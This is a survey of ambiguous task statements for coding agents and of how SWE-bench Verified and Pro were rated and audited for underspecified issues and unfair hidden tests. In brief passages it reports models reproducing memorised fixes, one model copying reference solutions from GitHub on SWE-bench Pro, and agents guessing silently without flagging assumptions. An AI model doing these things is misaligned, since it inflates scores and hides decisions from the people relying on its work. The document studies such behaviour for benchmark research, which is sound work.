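# Measuring ambiguity in programming tasks and whether coding agents ask or guess

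## Ambiguous programming tasks and what an agent can do about them

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It reads files, edits code, runs commands and checks the output until it judges the job finished. It works from a task statement, a written description of what to build or fix. This may be a bug report (an "issue") on GitHub, where many programmers keep and discuss their code, or a line a user types into a terminal.

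Task statements leave things out. Mitsui (2026) notes in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* that a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere leaves open what a negative radius means, and a request for the n-th term of a sequence leaves open whether n starts at zero or one. Mitsui does not call these gaps defects, because a requirement that answered every such question would already be the program. Many such gaps are harmless, but others change what the finished code does. Since about 2023, researchers have been trying to measure how common the harmful gaps are and whether agents notice them, ask about them or guess.

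### One request and its gaps

Take an invented case. The owner of a small billing application gives an agent this request:

> Add an export of overdue invoices to the billing page. Leave out invoices below the collection minimum. The export must not change any stored data. Mark each exported invoice as "reminder sent".

The request doesn't specify a file format, but this hardly matters because the repository (the project's folder of code) already has three exports, all of which write CSV files (plain-text tables) through the same helper function. "Overdue" is harder to interpret because the application's dashboard turns an invoice red the day after its due date, while its reminder mailer waits 14 days, and the owner could mean either. The code, settings and documentation contain no figure for the collection minimum. An export that marks invoices changes stored data, because "reminder sent"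 is a stored field on the invoice.

A statement is *ambiguous* when it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different code, as "overdue" does here. It is *underspecified* when it omits information that a correct solution needs and the available materials don't provide, such as the collection minimum. It is *contradictory* when its requirements cannot all be met, as with the ban on changing data and the instruction to mark invoices.

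Researchers use these words differently. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same three kinds. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates "semantic ambiguity", where each reading gives a different but complete answer, from underspecification, where nobody can solve the task without the missing fact. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats everything as ambiguity and sorts it into ten types, including undefined terms, tie-breaking rules, units and rounding. Its opening example asks for "the square of A + B", which can mean (A + B)² or A² + B. If A = 2 and B = 3, the answers are 25 and 7.

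*HiddenLens* (2026) offers a more formal version. Let W(R) be everything a competent software architect must assume or satisfy to implement a requirement R correctly, and E(R) the part of it that R states outright. The hidden assumptions are the remainder:

A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

On this account, ambiguity lies in E(R), where the words are present but have conflicting interpretations. "Overdue" is in E(R), and the amount of the collection minimum is in A(R).

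This definition suits coding agents poorly because it considers only the sentence. A(R) includes the CSV format, even though an agent can find that out in a few seconds. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical test: a statement is underspecified if the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. An expert would open the existing exports and write CSV, so under this test the format no longer counts as underspecified, but the collection minimum still does. The paper also divides what agents learn from users into "navigational" details, meaning which files to change, and "informational" details, meaning the expected behaviour or the nature of the error. It treats navigational details as redundant because the agent can recover them from the code.

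It isn't always clear whether the code can settle a question or only a person can. *SWE-Clar* (2026) warns its question-asking agent that existing behaviour is evidence, but not proof, of what the client now wants. Suppose the mailer's 14 days were the only definition of "overdue" in the repository. Copying it would be sensible, but it would be wrong if the owner wants the export because 14 days has turned out to be too slow.

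### What the agent can do

An agent given this request can investigate, ask, state an assumption and proceed, guess silently, or stop. It can also combine these options, and should do so for this request.

Investigating takes computing time but doesn't require anyone's attention. In this example, the agent can determine the file format and find the two conflicting definitions of "overdue", so it knows it has a real question to ask and can name the alternatives. It can't find the collection minimum by reading.

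Asking gets the agent an answer ("14 days, same as the mailer, and the minimum is 50 euros"), but the answer takes time, and products handle the wait differently. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions. By default a question stays open until the user answers, but the user can set a limit of one, five or ten minutes, after which the agent carries on using its own judgement. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers, describes a question tool that lets the agent keep working while it waits. The agent could, for example, write the CSV code while the owner decides what "overdue" means.

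*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends that an agent decide which questions to ask by searching for corner cases where plausible readings of the requirement lead to different behaviour. For example, an invoice five days late belongs in the export under the dashboard's rule but not under the mailer's. If the agent can find no input on which the readings differ, the owner's answer would not change what the program should do.

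An agent that states an assumption delivers a finished export with a note that it counts an invoice as overdue 14 days after the due date, and that one constant in the code changes this. The owner can correct the assumption in a minute if they read the note. OpenAI's guide generally favours this approach. Its suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, and to stop for clarification only when the scope changes significantly, when it is concretely blocked, when the user has a decision to make, or before an irreversible or destructive action. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise expects agents to fill in details on their own while keeping real-world side effects under control. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) leaves more to Claude's judgement. Claude should infer unstated preferences, such as staying in the programming language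 the user already works in, but should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

An agent that guesses silently can write exactly the same code as one that states its assumption, but the owner gets no sign that there was a choice. If the guess is wrong, the owner finds out only when a customer who is three days late complains about being chased, or never finds out.

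Mitsui's experiments show that later checks are poor at catching this. Mitsui built 40 small tasks, each with one planted open decision and two reference programs that differ only in that decision. Three models then wrote 600 test suites from the requirements, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that could distinguish the two programs. When a model reviewed the finished specification, tests and code for possible departures from the user's intent, it named the planted decision in 4 of 30 reviews. All 30 reviews of the requirement alone named it. But those reviews listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of the points concerned the planted decision, so a person would have had to read many points unrelated to it.

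Rerunning the model does not reveal that it guessed either. According to Mitsui's summary of *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models given an underspecified requirement tend to choose one interpretation and repeat it, so five identical answers are not evidence that the requirement was clear.

An agent that stops reports the problem and perhaps hands over some partial code. Stopping would be absurd for the file format, but it may be right for the contradiction if nobody is there to answer, because once live invoices are marked "reminder sent", the mailer may skip customers who never got a reminder. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* calls for explicit approval from a stakeholder before any irreversible or externally visible action. For other actions, the best move depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong and how much trouble a wrong guess would cause compared with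 an interruption.

### How benchmarks grade code

Most published figures for coding agents come from benchmarks that grade by running tests. SWE-bench established this format, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. Each task comes from a resolved GitHub issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the repository and the text of the issue, which serves as its task statement. It does not see the *gold patch*, the code change that originally resolved the issue, or the *hidden tests* that will grade its own change. Some of these tests fail before the gold patch and pass after it, so they check the fix. Others pass both before and after, so they check that the agent has broken nothing else. The *resolve rate* is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes both groups of tests.

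Some studies report *pass@3* instead, the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of three attempts. Either figure measures a model together with its *scaffold*, the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and working loop. OpenAI cites GPT-4 scores on a smaller version of SWE-bench that range from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one.

The standard set-up includes nobody who can answer an agent's questions. Researchers studying these questions therefore add a *simulated user*, a language model that is given the full requirements and replies in place of a person. Vijayvargiya and colleagues instruct theirs to answer only from the complete issue text, and to say when it doesn't have the information. They acknowledge that it may still be more cooperative than real users.

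Suppose the invoice request were a task in such a benchmark, with a gold patch that used the 14-day rule and a hidden test checking that an invoice ten days late stays out of the export. One agent asks the simulated user and is told "14 days". Another finds the rule in the mailer, adopts it and flags the assumption. A third guesses 14 because it is a common number. All three pass with the same score. As Trinh and colleagues point out, a benchmark that rewards only correct execution cannot distinguish a lucky guess from an answer the agent worked to get. It can also fail a well-reasoned choice. If the project had used the dashboard's rule instead, the agent that studied the mailer and declared its assumption would have scored zero, the same as an agent that never noticed the ambiguity.

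Allowing repeated attempts increases the role of luck. An agent that picks between two readings at random passes half the time on one attempt, but has a 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, chance of passing at least once in three. If the task has two independent ambiguities of this kind, the chances are 25% and about 58%. Real models are less random than that. If a model always settles on the same reading, three attempts are no more likely than one to resolve that ambiguity correctly, and the score depends on whether the model's habits happen to match the project's.

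Some correct guesses may come from what a model saw in training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues noticed that Qwen 3 Coder filled in missing details from its internal knowledge, and they suspect that these correct assumptions inflated its results. The issues and fixes in SWE-bench are public, so a model may well have seen them in training, but that wouldn't help it guess the missing details of a task in a private billing application.

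Mitsui objects, more fundamentally, that hidden tests treat one reading as correct before anyone has consulted a person, when many open decisions have no correct answer until somebody makes them. For example, both rules for "overdue" are good.

### Scoring the questions

The resolve rate doesn't measure any of this, so researchers also score agents on asking questions. The simplest method sorts whole tasks by whether the statement is missing necessary information and whether the agent asked anything.

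| | Agent asks | Agent does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Statement has a real gap | Necessary question (true positive) | Missed question (false negative) |
| Statement has no real gap | Needless question (false positive) | Justified silence (true negative) |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of complete statements on which the agent asks a question. The *false-negative rate* is the share of incomplete statements on which it doesn't ask. Both are necessary because an agent can easily get a perfect score on either one alone. An agent that never asks has a false-positive rate of zero, and it still classifies half the statements correctly if the set has equal numbers of complete and incomplete ones.

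The table is crude because any question on an incomplete task counts as a success. *Precision* and *recall* are calculated from individual questions and gaps. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of the real gaps that its questions resolve. The invoice request has three real gaps: the meaning of "overdue", the collection minimum, and the conflict over marking invoices. If the agent asks about "overdue", the conflict, the file format, and which folder holds the export code, two of its four questions target a real gap, so precision is 50%. Those questions resolve two of the three gaps, so recall is 67%. The agent still does not know the minimum, so the export will be wrong, even though the task counts as a correct decision to ask in the four-cell table.

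An agent can get high recall by asking many questions, or high precision by asking a single safe one, so studies usually combine the two in a harmonic mean (F1). HiL-Bench calls its version Ask-F1. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits a question only if it matches a gap that no earlier question has covered, while HiL-Bench (Trinh and colleagues) credits any question relevant to a gap. An agent that asks about "overdue" twice therefore loses precision under the CONTRA rule but not under the HiL-Bench rule, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

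All of these scores presuppose that somebody has already decided which gaps in the task statement are real. The cleanest designs measure those gaps separately from what the agent does about them. For ClarifyCodeBench, two doctoral students deleted information from complete programming problems and, for each deletion, wrote down the question that would recover it and the answer. No models were involved until this was done. OpenAI had developers rate the severity of gaps in SWE-bench issues without involving an agent.

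Other studies use agents to judge whether a task statement is ambiguous. *TestJack* (2026) counts a requirement as ambiguous when the prompt does not state it and most models that otherwise pass the task skip it. Pu and colleagues delete a detail, run agents on what remains, and label the gap "benign" if the agents reliably succeed without it. These methods usefully ignore gaps that do not matter in practice, such as the CSV format, but their results depend on which models took part. If all the models default to 14 days for "overdue" and the hidden tests agree, the gap is not counted, even though the owner of the billing application has still not defined the word.

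## SWE-bench Verified: developers rate issue descriptions

The first large measurement of gaps in task statements came from OpenAI's effort to repair SWE-bench. OpenAI had found that some of the benchmark's tasks looked hard or impossible for any agent to solve, so scores understated what models could do. It had 93 developers with Python experience screen 1,699 tasks, drawn at random from the benchmark's 2,294, and published the results in August 2024. The 500 tasks it kept became SWE-bench Verified, which soon replaced the original as the usual test of coding agents.

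Before the rating began, OpenAI engineers labelled 50 tasks, and developers had to pass a test based on them to take part. The developers did not need to know the 12 projects in advance, but they had time to get to know each codebase. Three developers separately rated each task, scoring the issue text and the hidden tests and justifying both scores in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long the fix would take, reported any other serious problem and stated how confident they were. OpenAI released all the ratings, so other researchers have recounted them.

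### The two scales

Both scores run from 0 to 3. In paraphrase, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* define them like this:

| Score | Issue text | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | Every possible solution passes |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but there is a sensible reading | Most correct solutions pass, though an unusual one may fail |
| 2 | The text is vague, and it is unclear what would count as success | Some perfectly reasonable solutions fail |
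| 3 | A reader can hardly tell what to do without more information | The tests are too narrow or too broad, or check something other than the issue |

OpenAI treats scores of 0 and 1 as minor and 2 and 3 as severe. Descriptions scored 1 and 2 both lack details, so the rater chooses between them by deciding whether an experienced engineer could fill in the gaps sensibly. If the invoice request had left out only the file format, it would get a 0 or a 1, because the repository shows which format to use. If it had left out the collection minimum, it would get at least a 2.

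The raters had to imagine being an engineer who had full access to the code but only the issue text to explain the task. They were not to follow external links or read the discussion below the issue, because an agent would see neither. However, they had to study the pull request (the proposed code change, with its discussion) before rating the issue, so they had seen the finished fix. Knowing the fix may make a vague issue seem clearer than it is, so some of the low scores could be too generous.

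### scikit-learn issue 14520

OpenAI's main example of a bad task comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user reports that `TfidfVectorizer`, a class that turns texts into numbers, accepts a `copy` setting but ignores it. The user links to two lines of code, points out that the second always uses `copy=False`, and asks whether they have overlooked something.

The user never says what should change. An agent first has to decide whether the behaviour is a bug. If it is, the agent could reasonably make the setting work, remove it, correct the documentation, or keep the setting and warn people that it does nothing. The maintainers chose the warning and settled its wording in the pull request, which the agent can't see.

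The hidden test passes `copy=True` and requires a deprecation warning, Python's standard notice that a feature is due to be removed. The warning must say "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22", and then that backward compatibility ends in version 0.24. An agent fails this test if it makes `copy` work, or if it guesses the maintainers' decision correctly but writes "the copy parameter has no effect and will be removed". OpenAI considers the task nearly impossible and uses it in its instructions as the example of a 2 for the issue and a 3 for the tests.

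If the agent had been able to ask a maintainer whether to make `copy` work or remove it, the answer would have settled what to build. The agent would almost certainly still have failed, because the test requires the exact words of a warning, and few programmers would think to ask for those.

A task from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, is an example of a well-specified task. The issue gives one expression that crashes a function called `kernS`, along with the error message. The hidden test runs the same expression and checks the result. OpenAI's published example rating gives both the issue and the tests a 0, the best score.

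### One objection was enough

OpenAI used the most severe of the three scores, so it dropped a task if even one rater gave the issue a 2 or a 3. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other serious problems, which left about 540. From these it selected 500, taking as many as it could of those that would need more than an hour to fix and choosing the rest at random.

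The two complaints overlap heavily. The tests alone would have disqualified 61.1% of the tasks, so the other criteria removed at most another 7.2%. Up to 30% of the tasks were removed even though all three raters found the issue clear enough. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) counts 112 tasks on which all three raters faulted the tests, found the issue clear and reported no other major problem. Django issue 15869 is an example of a clear issue with an unfair test. It asks the web framework's developers to deprecate a template filter called `length_is`. A careful reader would see nothing to ask about, but the test requires a particular warning message.

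Discarding a task when any of the three raters objects to it catches most bad tasks, but it also removes good ones. Suppose that each rater wrongly flags a sound issue 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three would pass it with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the rule would discard about 27% of sound issues. Majority voting would discard 2.8%. At an error rate of 15%, the rule would flag 38.6% of the issues even if all of them were sound, almost exactly the figure OpenAI reported. Real raters read the same text and tend to have trouble with the same sentences, so their errors are not independent and the true loss is probably smaller.

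The rule suited OpenAI, which wanted 500 tasks it could trust and had plenty to choose from. If each rater has a 70% chance of noticing a real defect, three independent raters catch 97% of defects when one objection is enough, but only 78% when two are needed. OpenAI says the filtering was probably overzealous, so the 38.3% is a poor estimate of how many GitHub issues are underspecified.

The filter did remove real obstacles. With the best open-source scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. If it resolved 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that survived the filter, those tasks would account for about 10.5 of the original 16 percentage points. The other 5.5 points would have come from the 68.3% that OpenAI removed, so GPT-4o would have resolved roughly 8% of those. Easier tasks may explain part of the difference, but OpenAI also found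 that scores rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly for those that take less than an hour.

### How far the raters agreed

Whether 38.3% is far too high depends on how often the raters agreed. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, worked this out from the public ratings. They reduced each score to a yes or no (0 and 1 against 2 and 3) and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement:

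α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how often two raters of the same task disagree, and Dₑ is how often they would disagree if all the ratings were randomly shuffled among the tasks. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than shuffling, and negative for anything worse. It was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for issue clarity, though the same paper elsewhere gives 0.21 for issue clarity. Oliva and colleagues follow the usual convention that values below about 0.67 are too low to rely on.

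The raters' agreement looks much weaker after correcting for chance. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a Zhejiang University study that reuses the ratings, reports counts that imply the three raters were unanimous on 1,110 of the 1,699 issues and split two to one on the other 589. Two of the three pairs disagree in a two-to-one split, so a random pair of raters disagreed on 589 × ⅔ ÷ 1,699, or 23%, of the issues and agreed on 77%. Because most ratings were "clear", two raters would often agree by chance. An alpha of 0.24 implies that shuffled ratings would have produced disagreement on about 30% of the issues, so the raters did only modestly better than chance.

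These numbers also allow an estimate of how many issues a majority vote would have marked underspecified, a total that OpenAI's announcement does not give. If p is the share of all ratings that say "underspecified", randomly paired ratings disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting this to 30.4% gives a p of about 18.7%, or 953 of the 5,097 ratings. All three raters called 61 issues underspecified, which accounts for 183 of these ratings. The other 770 are spread over the 589 split issues, each with one or two, so about 181 issues must have two. Adding the 61 gives 242 issues, or 14%. With the lower alpha of 0.21, the result is 12%. The same calculation for the tests gives about 38%, though rounding in the published alpha could move that figure by three points either way.

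| Raters who must object | Underspecified issue | Unfair tests |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three (OpenAI's rule) | 38.3% | 61.1% |
| At least two (estimate) | 12–14% | about 38% |
| All three | 3.6% | 18.9% |

So the share of underspecified issues differs by a factor of ten between the strictest and loosest ways of counting the same ratings. A majority vote, the most natural single figure, puts it at about one in seven or eight. Random error alone doesn't explain the flags, however. If the raters had been flagging sound issues at random 15% of the time, all three would have flagged the same issue about six times, but they did so 61 times.

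Training raters better might not improve agreement much. Oliva and colleagues tried to repeat the exercise on 840 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection that nobody had rated. Seven software engineering researchers, four of whom co-wrote the paper, spent a week calibrating their judgement on OpenAI's published examples and then seven weeks rating. Two people rated each task, and the group met regularly to discuss disagreements. This took about 882 hours of work. Their weekly alpha ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for issue clarity and from slightly below zero to 0.39 for the tests. Agreement on tests was highest in the first week, when many tasks came from a project they had already discussed at length, and lowest when they reached a project they did not know well.

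Familiarity with a project could explain much of the disagreement. A regular contributor to Django knows how Django usually handles a bad argument and sees nothing missing in an issue that doesn't say, while a competent outsider sees two ways to handle it. Both may be rating honestly, because whether the available materials settle a question depends partly on how well the reader knows them. If two people often disagree about whether the same issue has a gap, a study that grades agents on whether they were right to ask will count some questions as needless that a reasonable developer would have asked.

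Even unanimous ratings contain mistakes. The Zhejiang team reviewed the tasks on which all three raters agreed and removed 34 from the issue-clarity set and 148 from the test set. Most of the 34 were issues rated clear although the key information was behind an external link. Most of the 148 had tests rated fair although they check for an exact error message that the issue never gives. The raters had unanimously approved about 660 sets of tests, so roughly a fifth of those approvals look wrong. Because no rater had objected, tasks like these could enter SWE-bench Verified. The research group Epoch AI tracks scores on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which cites an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty but now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed". Later audits have found considerably more unfair tests than that estimate suggests.

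### Replacing the raters with a model

Oliva and colleagues estimate that manual rating costs about $100 a task. They built SPICE to rate tasks with language models instead. To rate an issue, SPICE strips the formatting and gives the text to a model with a checklist of common faults, such as missing context or no way to reproduce the bug. The checklist comes from the written justifications OpenAI's raters gave for 20 issues on which all three raters agreed. To rate the tests, SPICE uses Aider, an open-source coding assistant that builds a compact map of the repository and reads the files touched by the gold patch and the tests. SPICE makes each assessment three times and takes the majority verdict, whereas OpenAI took the most severe of its raters' verdicts.

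On 110 tasks from OpenAI's set, the best model for each kind of rating matched the majority of the human raters 87.3% of the time on issue clarity and 68.5% on tests. If a human majority finds 12% to 14% of issues underspecified, a program that calls every issue clear would do about as well on issue clarity, at 86% to 88%. The comparison is rough because the 110 tasks were not a random sample, but accuracy alone is not very informative when so few issues are underspecified. Four members of the team that had rated the SWE-Gym tasks also checked SPICE's verdicts on 48 tasks by hand. They accepted 93.5% of the verdicts on issues and 60% of those on tests, and Oliva and colleagues advise human review for the tests.

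Later studies measured how many of the bad issues a model finds. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) compared several automated raters with OpenAI's labels, counting an issue as bad if at least one of its three human raters had flagged it. SPICE's prompt found 34% of these issues, and 59% of the issues it flagged were among them. With a prompt based on OpenAI's own instructions, the leading models of late 2025 found fewer. GPT-5.2 found 18%, Claude Opus 4.5 16% and Gemini 3 Pro 5%. At least one human had also flagged 80% to 92% of the issues that these models flagged. The low threshold for counting an issue as bad explains some of the misses.

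The Zhejiang team's test uses only issues on which the raters were unanimous, so disagreement among raters cannot excuse errors on it. Of its 300 Python issues, 18 are underspecified. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code could explore the repository freely. Running on the model Qwen3.8-27B, each found 2 of the 18 and raised no false alarms. With other models they found more but raised some false alarms, and their F1 scores never exceeded 53 out of 100. SPICE scored between 31 and 53 with the same models and wrongly flagged between 7% and 29% of the clear issues. The team's own tool, which looks up lessons from earlier human ratings before it judges a new task, scored higher, at 52 to 65.

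Training a model on OpenAI's annotations has not obviously solved the problem either. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on them and report 79% accuracy on issue clarity. But 329 of the 413 tasks they used to check it were clear, so answering "clear" every time would have scored 80%. On test quality, the model reached 67%, while always approving the tests would have scored 56%.

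These tools are at least cheap. Oliva and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 tasks costs $5.10, nearly all of it for assessing the tests. This may be too low, because their price table assumes about 9,500 input tokens (chunks of text) per task, while their own logs show a median of 75,000 for the test assessment alone. The Zhejiang team's reruns of SPICE with newer models cost about $6 to $36 per 1,000 tasks, still a tiny fraction of $100,000. Researchers can therefore label collections that would be too expensive to label by hand. SPICE has labelled 6,802 tasks from 291 projects and marked 41.5% of the issues as underspecified. Issues outside the 12 well-kept projects of SWE-bench may well be less clearly specified, but SPICE flags clear issues too often for this figure to establish that.

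### Raters who could not ask

The raters had to assume that they were "not able to ask for clarification". This matched SWE-bench, where an agent has nobody to ask, and OpenAI considered it unfair to test agents on issues that failed under this condition. But hardly anyone can understand an issue scored 3 without further information, and in ordinary work a developer would get that information by asking. The raters could take such help into account only when they estimated how long a fix would take. For that estimate, they were to assume that somebody had already clarified any issue too vague to attempt.

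OpenAI's filter therefore removed the vague issues that raters could find, which are the ones where a question would have mattered most. The most widely quoted scores for coding agents come from the remaining tasks, so an agent gains nothing in those scores from recognising a vague issue and asking about it. Some smaller gaps remain, because an issue passes with a score of 1 if it leaves blanks that have a sensible reading. An agent can still score by filling in these blanks without asking, whether or not it tells anyone.

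The discarded issues, about 650 in all, were written by real users, and for each at least one developer has explained in writing what is wrong. They are hard to use for studying agents' questions because they lack a complete version of the request that a simulated user could answer from. The pull request shows what the maintainers finally did, but not always what the reporter wanted or what else would have been acceptable. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore used issues that had passed the filter and removed details from them.

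## Audits of 2026: hidden tests that demand unstated details

Whether an issue is clear depends on who reads it, which is one reason the 2024 raters disagreed so often. Auditors in 2026 relied less on the reader's judgment by comparing the task statement with the hidden tests and looking for anything the tests require but the statement omits. In an October 2026 study, Fei Ding calls such a mismatch a specification-oracle gap, using the software-testing term "oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's output is correct.

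Hidden tests inevitably contain things the agent has not seen. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes unseen examples, which are fair, from unseen requirements, which are not. If a specification asks a program to handle all valid JSON files, a test may use a JSON file the agent has not seen. If the specification asks for JSON and CSV support, a test that also demands YAML adds a requirement.

*TestJack* defines B(P) as the behaviour that the statement requires and B(T₀) as the behaviour that the tests check. In a well-formed task, B(T₀) ⊆ B(P), so the tests check only what the statement requires. If they check more, an agent has to guess the excess, B(T₀) \ B(P). If they check less, incomplete code can pass, because the required behaviour in B(P) \ B(T₀) is never tested.

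The unstated details that hidden tests demand are not quite the same as the ambiguity a user would notice. Suppose a hidden test for the invoice export required a column headed `days_late`. The owner of the billing application does not care what the column is called, but the missing name would count as a gap, just as the missing meaning of "overdue" would, and an agent could fail the task on either.

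### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had created 18 months earlier. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI audited the 138 of the 500 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were "narrow", meaning that they enforced particular implementation details. In 26 (18.8%), they were "wide", meaning that they checked functionality the statement did not mention. The other 7 flawed tasks (5.1%) had different problems.

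OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. In the issue, a user asks for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints and shows the output they want. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue. An agent that produces exactly the requested diagram but gives its function a different name fails with an import error before the tests check any output.

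The example of a wide test comes from a sympy pull request that fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task statement describes only one, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. In that case, an agent that solved every fair task but could not guess unstated details would score about 84%, which is close to what the best models were already scoring.

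GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter may have been added around version 4.1, which is correct. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per task. On some tasks, each model reproduced details of the original fix that it could only have known from training.

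### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. Each issue comes with a list of requirements and interfaces that people wrote for the benchmark, so agents should have less to guess. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, a second OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken.

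An automated filter first used the statements, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks. Two reviews of these tasks followed. In one, agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated each task several times, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task, forming their own view from the statement, the tests and the gold patch before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

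OpenAI sorts the defects into four types:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce implementation details that the statement does not specify, as in the pylint task.
- *Underspecified prompts* omit requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete code can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

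In February OpenAI used the name "wide tests" for what it now calls underspecified prompts, which moved the fault from the tests to the task statement. Either description is fair, since an editor could repair the sympy task by deleting tests or by adding the two missing issues to the statement. Misleading prompts are worse for an agent that follows instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary book catalogue whose statement asks for one space where the hidden test expects two.

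The engineers and the agents often differed over the type of defect. For the categories that the agents' review flagged, the engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of cases. This figure does not measure how often they agreed that a task was broken. The engineers also gave several labels to more tasks than the agents did. The widest difference was over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) and the agents for 4.1% (about 30).

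"Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks, yet they counted only 249 as broken, and OpenAI does not explain why the other 37 were excluded. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher.

The 80.3% score is also hard to reconcile with the audit. Low-coverage tests do not reject correct solutions, so excluding them leaves roughly 23% to 25% of tasks with defects that could. An agent that failed all of those tasks and solved everything else would score about 75% to 77%. The best models must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests demanded unstated details or contradicted the statement. Some of these passes may have been lucky guesses, but Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks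 it solved. Only 237 of those successes remained once they blocked access to the site.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro about five months after making it. It named no replacement and called for new, purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers. It pointed out that issues and pull requests come out of long exchanges between contributors and maintainers, and that the accompanying tests are meant to check one particular change.

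### What the repository settles

OpenAI gave its investigator agents the task's repository and a working environment so that they could distinguish ordinary ambiguity from true underspecification. The agents could read nearby code for conventions, run the tests, and study where earlier attempts had gone wrong. An investigator would therefore excuse an unstated file format for the invoice export, but not an unstated function name that was required and couldn't be inferred from the project's conventions.

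*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) used a model to judge how much a hint gives away, which depends partly on whether the name in the hint already exists in the repository. The model was correct about whether a name existed for all 31 names checked when it had code search results, and for 18 of them when it did not.

Aggarwal and Hu nevertheless did not give their judges the repository, partly to keep the method cheap. The judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read only the statement and the tests. They had to imagine competent developers who know the project each writing a correct fix from the statement, then decide whether all of those fixes would pass. A score of 1 or 2 means that they would. A score of 3 means that the tests accept only one of several valid outcomes, such as an exact message. A score of 4 means that the tests check how the fix is written, for example by calling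 a private function. The method flags a task only if both models score it 3 or higher.

One flagged Django task asks for a fix to a date field that crashes when a request contains an enormous year. The tests require the function to return exactly the string "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests.

On 206 tasks kept aside for checking, the pair flagged 89% of those that earlier audits had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. But both groups contain only clear cases. The "fine" tasks are ones that at least 90% of leading agents solve, so the 4% figure is weak evidence of how often the pair would wrongly flag borderline tasks. That figure also comes entirely from SWE-bench Verified, because Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-bench Pro tasks they knew to be sound.

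The audits count different things, so their totals are not directly comparable:

| Audit | Benchmark | What counts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February | Verified, hard tasks only | Any serious flaw | 82 of 138 (59.4%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | Tests that reject some reasonable fix | 117 of 500 (23%) |
| OpenAI, July: agents and a researcher | Pro | Any of the four defects | 200 of 731 (27.4%) |
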